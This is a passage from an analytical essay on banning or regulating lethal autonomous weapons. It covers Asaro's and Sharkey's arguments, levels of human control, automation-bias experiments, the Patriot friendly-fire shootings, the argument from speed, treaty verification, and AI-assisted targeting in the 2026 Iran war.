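The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made a different case against a ban in 2012. They argued that autonomous weapons were certain to come, but gradually. If each new weapon is only slightly more automated than the last, it is hard to say where a treaty should draw the line. They also argued that some of the weapons would be more precise and so spare civilians. They concluded that a ban was unworkable and ethically questionable. Instead, they urged the United States to help set international norms before opinion settled on either a ban or no limits at all. They thought there was little to argue about in the belief that a machine must never replace a human conscience, because people either accepted it or did not.

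Asaro answers that inventing a technology does not guarantee that people will adopt it. His example was the electric car, which had existed for a century and was still not certain to replace petrol cars, though that comparison looks weaker now that electric cars are common. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate those weapons, but they made them harder to produce profitably or to use without repercussions. If a series of small steps leads somewhere unacceptable, he sees that as a reason to choose a stopping point in advance. He would stop where a person is no longer meaningfully involved in each decision to use lethal force, and he thinks his argument from law shows that this choice rests on more than intuition.

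Anderson and Waxman were right that autonomy would arrive step by step. Overton (2026) notes in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* that 13 years of UN talks have produced no binding rules. But this does not show the weapons were inevitable, since states have never tried banning them.

### What dignity adds

Dignity is supposed to explain why it would be wrong to let a machine kill even if it applied the law without error. Asaro's 2012 article mentions dignity only briefly, but his *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) explains it at more length. Proportionality involves the value of a life, or of a water supply to a community, and he thinks such values are not numbers and computers do not understand them. He argues that training an algorithm to learn them from data avoids a responsibility that belongs to people, so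 any life that an algorithm decides to take is "by definition, taken arbitrarily". But a definition will not persuade Arkin, who would say that a robot following the law had good reasons to fire.

Asaro's argument about weapons that hunt people is stronger. To build one, engineers must write a target profile, a digital description of the people it should attack. In his view this "pre-authorizes" the killing of anyone who fits it, before anybody has considered that person. He contrasts this with attacking a tank and accepting that the crew may die. Force in war is meant to stop the enemy from using force, and killing is only a means to that. A machine that targets people makes killing them the goal. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns added that the victims of such a machine cannot appeal to its humanity.

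Much of this is also true of older weapons. A rifleman killed by artillery could not plead with the gun crew, who never saw him. Amanda Sharkey supports a ban but concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending dignity, and that the word has too many meanings to be the only basis for the case against them. She recommends combining the appeal to dignity with other objections, such as the risk to civilians and to international stability. She also surveys the argument that autonomous weapons expose their targets to danger while their users stay safe. This is equally true of the remotely piloted Reaper, which Asaro does not want to ban.

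Asaro could reply that an artillery officer at least decides to attack particular troops at a particular time, while the author of a target profile knows neither who will die nor when. The difference is real, but it is one of degree. A drone that attacks armed men in one field for ten minutes is not very different from a barrage, but one that searches a whole province for a week is much harder to defend.

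### A ban on weapons that target people

In 2025 Asaro, speaking for ICRAC, followed a two-part approach that the Red Cross had proposed. Machines could select military objects such as tanks and bases under human supervision, but never people or civilian objects, even where the law would allow an attack. This is hard to reconcile with his 2012 principle, which required a human decision in every use of lethal force, because a tank usually has people in it.

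The narrower ban has other supporters. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, citing dignity and the danger of biased algorithms. In August, the Red Cross called for bans on these weapons and on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). On 3 December, twelve days after the Geneva conference ended, the Red Cross's law blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which urges governments to revisit a specific ban on weapons that target people.

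Such a ban would apply where the case against the machines is strongest. Sparrow conceded that a robot might recognise a tank very reliably, but no profile could determine whether the man in the farmhouse was a lawful target. J. S. Canning, an American naval engineer, had made a similar proposal in 2006 to "let machines target other machines". Noel Sharkey objected that a robot often cannot hit a weapon without hitting whoever is holding it, and might mistake a little girl's ice cream for a gun. The Zaporizhzhia strike raises a similar difficulty, because the drone was looking for fuel containers and a ban only on weapons that target people would not have forbidden it. Asaro's 2025 rule would have, since a petrol station is normally a civilian object.

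## Sharkey's levels of human control and the argument from speed

Asaro wants a person to be meaningfully involved in every decision to use lethal force, which leaves open how much that person must know and do. Noel Sharkey looked for an answer in psychology. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he turned his 2014 proposal to focus on human control into a scale of levels of supervision. He wrote a short version for diplomats, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which ICRAC submitted to the CCW's expert group in April 2018.

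### Fast and slow reasoning

Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic reasoning from slow, deliberative reasoning. People use the first to ride a bicycle or play tennis and the second to make a diplomatic decision. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people can override it only if they have the time and attention.

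Sharkey thinks automatic reasoning is dangerous in anyone supervising a weapon. People who reason automatically settle on one interpretation and stop doubting it. They also invent intentions to fit what they see, so an operator watching men load muckrakes onto a truck might take the rakes for rifles. They tend to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, which is called automation bias. And they overlook information they haven't seen. An operator may feel sure that a man firing a rifle is an enemy, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

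### The five levels

Sharkey adapted his levels from engineers' research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable only if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable, because of automation bias |
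| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable, because there is no room for doubt |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement | Unacceptable, because the weapon is autonomous |

Sharkey's verdict on level 3 is the most striking, because level 3 weapons have a human in the loop. He argues that level 4 undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects.

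He concludes that control is meaningful only if a commander or operator meets five conditions. The person should:

1. be fully aware of the situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate about the target, whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and what harm it might do incidentally or by accident;
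5. have a way to suspend or call off the attack quickly.

Taken literally, these conditions would rule out a good deal of ordinary artillery fire, because commanders rarely know everything about a target area and gunners cannot call back a shell.

### How people treat a computer's advice

Sharkey's main experimental evidence comes from the engineer Mary Cummings. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and it expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send to a newly discovered target. They trained 64 students at the University of Virginia for about 90 minutes, then gave them printed tables of missiles and targets. Each student did the task once unaided and once with symbols ranking the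 three possible missiles. For half of the students, the top recommendation was wrong because the algorithm could not take into account intelligence that the students had.

The students decided faster with the rankings. The rankings made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but students gave significantly more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in forty). Cummings and Guerlain left the recommendations out of their next prototype.

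Sharkey cites this study against level 3, but it was closer to level 2, because the students chose from a ranked list. They were also choosing a missile, not a target. The study better supports his warning about level 2, that people will tend to pick whatever is at the top of the list. We would expect people to do worse with bad advice than with good advice, so comparing bad advice with no advice would be more informative. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study that did this, in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. When the computer's advice was wrong, pilots who had it did worse than pilots who had no advice.

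*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed incorrect computer instructions even though they could have checked them. In a later flight simulation, people who had to justify their performance made fewer such errors. This is a practical reason to hold operators responsible, in addition to Sparrow's and Asaro's moral reasons.

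A newer experiment had more encouraging results. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which they thought came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led the cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

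Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task in practice, getting 77% right against the public's 52%, but the difference remained after adjusting for this. Everyone in the experiment had to answer before seeing the advice. An operator at level 3 sees the computer's choice first, as does Sparrow's fighter pilot with his moving icons, so the experiment probably understates the danger in those cases. It also suggests that asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the machine's could help.

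People can also make the opposite mistake. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Cummings puts more of the blame on a display that did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew thought it was descending towards them when it was climbing away. On either account, people made the final decision and got it wrong because they lacked time or clear information.

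### The Patriot shootings

Sharkey's example of a failure at level 4 is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Cummings writes that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The shootings happened in 2003, though she and Sharkey both date them to 2004. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, dates the loss of the Tornado to 22 March 2003. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) dates the two shootings to late March and early April of that year.

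The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the Patriots' performance. The batteries had mistaken one aircraft for a ballistic missile and the other for a missile that homes in on radar. The batteries operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained their crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. The board recommended giving operators more control.

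The board also found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly and that batteries often lacked access to other units' information. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's later work on keeping Patriot crews vigilant, attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The shootings fit Sharkey's account of level 4, but because they had several causes, they cannot show how much a longer veto would have helped.

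The batteries also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that friendly fire made up 18% of the Patriots' engagements and called that rate unacceptable.

### The argument from speed

If combat becomes too fast for people to deliberate, Sharkey's conditions may be impossible to meet. Sparrow predicted this problem in 2007. Faster missiles with better guidance keep shortening the time a pilot has to react. Sparrow expected that pilots would eventually have too little time to make decisions their survival depended on, and that only robots could then take part in such fighting.

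He added that an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, or destroy the equipment that carries the signal. If every robot needs permission to fire, a successful attack on the links could disable all of them at once. Weapons that need supervision would therefore be at a disadvantage against weapons that do not. Once one country fielded unsupervised weapons, every other country would have a strong incentive to follow.

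The argument also has a moral side. An army that waits for human approval may lose soldiers it could have saved, or lose a war fought to protect its own civilians from an aggressor. If the aggressor does not require human approval, insisting on it could lead to more deaths.

Military planners take the need for speed seriously. The Defense Science Board criticised the Patriot's automatic operation in Iraq but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require an automatic design. Kahn and colleagues write that the United States, China and Russia are experimenting with AI in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

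But armed forces have sometimes chosen to add a human decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for ICRAC, describe the case of Britain's Brimstone missile. An early version could only find targets on its own, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. The case shows that the pressure to remove people depends on the enemy and the mission. It does not refute Sparrow's prediction, because the Taliban could not threaten British aircraft as a major power could.

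### Should anyone slow down?

Sharkey answers the argument from speed by saying that a person who has only a few seconds to veto an attack does not control it. The evidence on automation bias supports him, but someone who accepts the argument could agree and conclude that the person should be removed altogether. To avoid that conclusion, Sharkey needs to give a reason why armies should fight more slowly.

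Asaro answers the argument from speed by pointing out that we usually blame people less for decisions they had to make in a rush or without enough information. He argues that it is therefore irresponsible to design systems that force people to make more decisions this way. Engineers can make a person perform as badly as a machine by taking away the time to think, but that is no reason to judge the machine by a lower standard. This is convincing when an army sets the pace itself, for example by building a system that gives its officers targets faster than they can examine them. It is much less convincing when the enemy has launched a missile, because the defenders did not choose how much time they would have.

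Asaro also warns that machines reacting to one another could start or escalate a war that no political leader intended. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones index of American shares. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that Altmann and Frank Sauer raised a similar concern in 2017, that war could move faster than human minds can follow.

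The flash crash analogy may understate the danger, since an exchange can halt trading and cancel transactions, but nobody can undo a missile strike that has killed people. The risk of escalation also undermines the claim that speed brings victory. If both sides automate, neither gains a lasting advantage, and both have less time to discover a mistake.

Competitive pressure can therefore also be a reason for a treaty. According to Sparrow, each country wants unsupervised weapons largely because its rivals may have them. A country could safely give them up if it was confident its rivals had too. A treaty would not help against a state that refused to join, and Russia and the United States both resisted binding rules in November 2026.

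### Defence against incoming weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini look for rules that more governments might accept. Their proposal would normally require level 1 or 2 but would let states negotiate exceptions. Level 3 could be enough if commanders had chosen the targets in advance and a person then confirmed that nothing had changed. It could also be enough on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians. Sparrow conceded in 2016 that machines might identify some targets reliably in restricted settings of this sort.

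They would allow level 4 only for purely defensive systems, such as the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, when these protect inhabited places or vehicles from incoming shells and rockets. In their version of level 4, a supervisor can override the weapon and abort the attack. They acknowledge that some attacks come too fast even for a supervisor to intervene, and suggest a special regime with colour-coded displays showing how closely an object resembles a known projectile. They reject level 5, and they would demand more human control over weapons that learn, operate in swarms or circle while looking for targets.

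This exception departs from Sharkey's blanket rejection of level 4, but it fits the Berlin statement he signed in 2010, which allowed for automation against immediate threats to life. Asaro also thought states could debate exempting missile defences from a ban. The exception is a concession to the argument from speed where that argument is strongest, because an incoming rocket leaves no time for deliberation and shooting it down usually kills nobody.

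But the Patriots were defensive too, and they killed three airmen. Any exception for missile defence would therefore have to depend on what else is in the sky. A system that can safely fire by itself over a base under rocket attack may need much closer supervision when thousands of friendly aircraft are flying past.

### Could anyone verify a treaty?

Asaro expected a ban to be about as difficult to implement as other arms control treaties, which seems optimistic. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a weapon that needs human approval and one that does not may be a software setting. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, built for the border with North Korea, could reportedly operate fully autonomously, though Amoroso and Tamburrini found no sign that anyone had activated that mode. An inspector examining the gun could not tell how its owners would use it in a war.

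Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that states keep a record of every engagement. If there was enough evidence of illegal autonomous operation, a treaty organisation could ask to see the records. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require states to declare which weapons they wanted to operate under an exception, and why.

After a suspicious attack, such records could help establish what happened, if the state handed them over and had not falsified them. They could not stop a government from switching its weapons to autonomous operation on the first day of a war. A country that feared this might keep autonomous software ready for its own weapons, so a treaty would probably slow the competition rather than end it.

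### The Iran war

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how fast armies can attack while people still approve the strikes. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to get. Before the war, twenty people in an American corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

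That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average does not measure how long anyone spent on each decision, because many people can work at the same time and planners may have chosen some targets long before. Maven was also not an autonomous weapon. It reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). On Sharkey's scale, Maven's use would be level 2 if officers chose from a list of targets, or level 3 if they approved targets the software had selected.

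One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The cause is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

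A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to this attack, because a person approved it. Sharkey's conditions would have applied, since they require up-to-date knowledge of the target and time to consider it. If the officials' account is right, at least the up-to-date knowledge was missing. Asaro's criticism of systems that rush people may also apply, depending on how long the officers had and who set the pace. Commanders may have had good reasons to hurry attacks on missile launchers that Iran could move or fire, but those reasons apply much less to a building.
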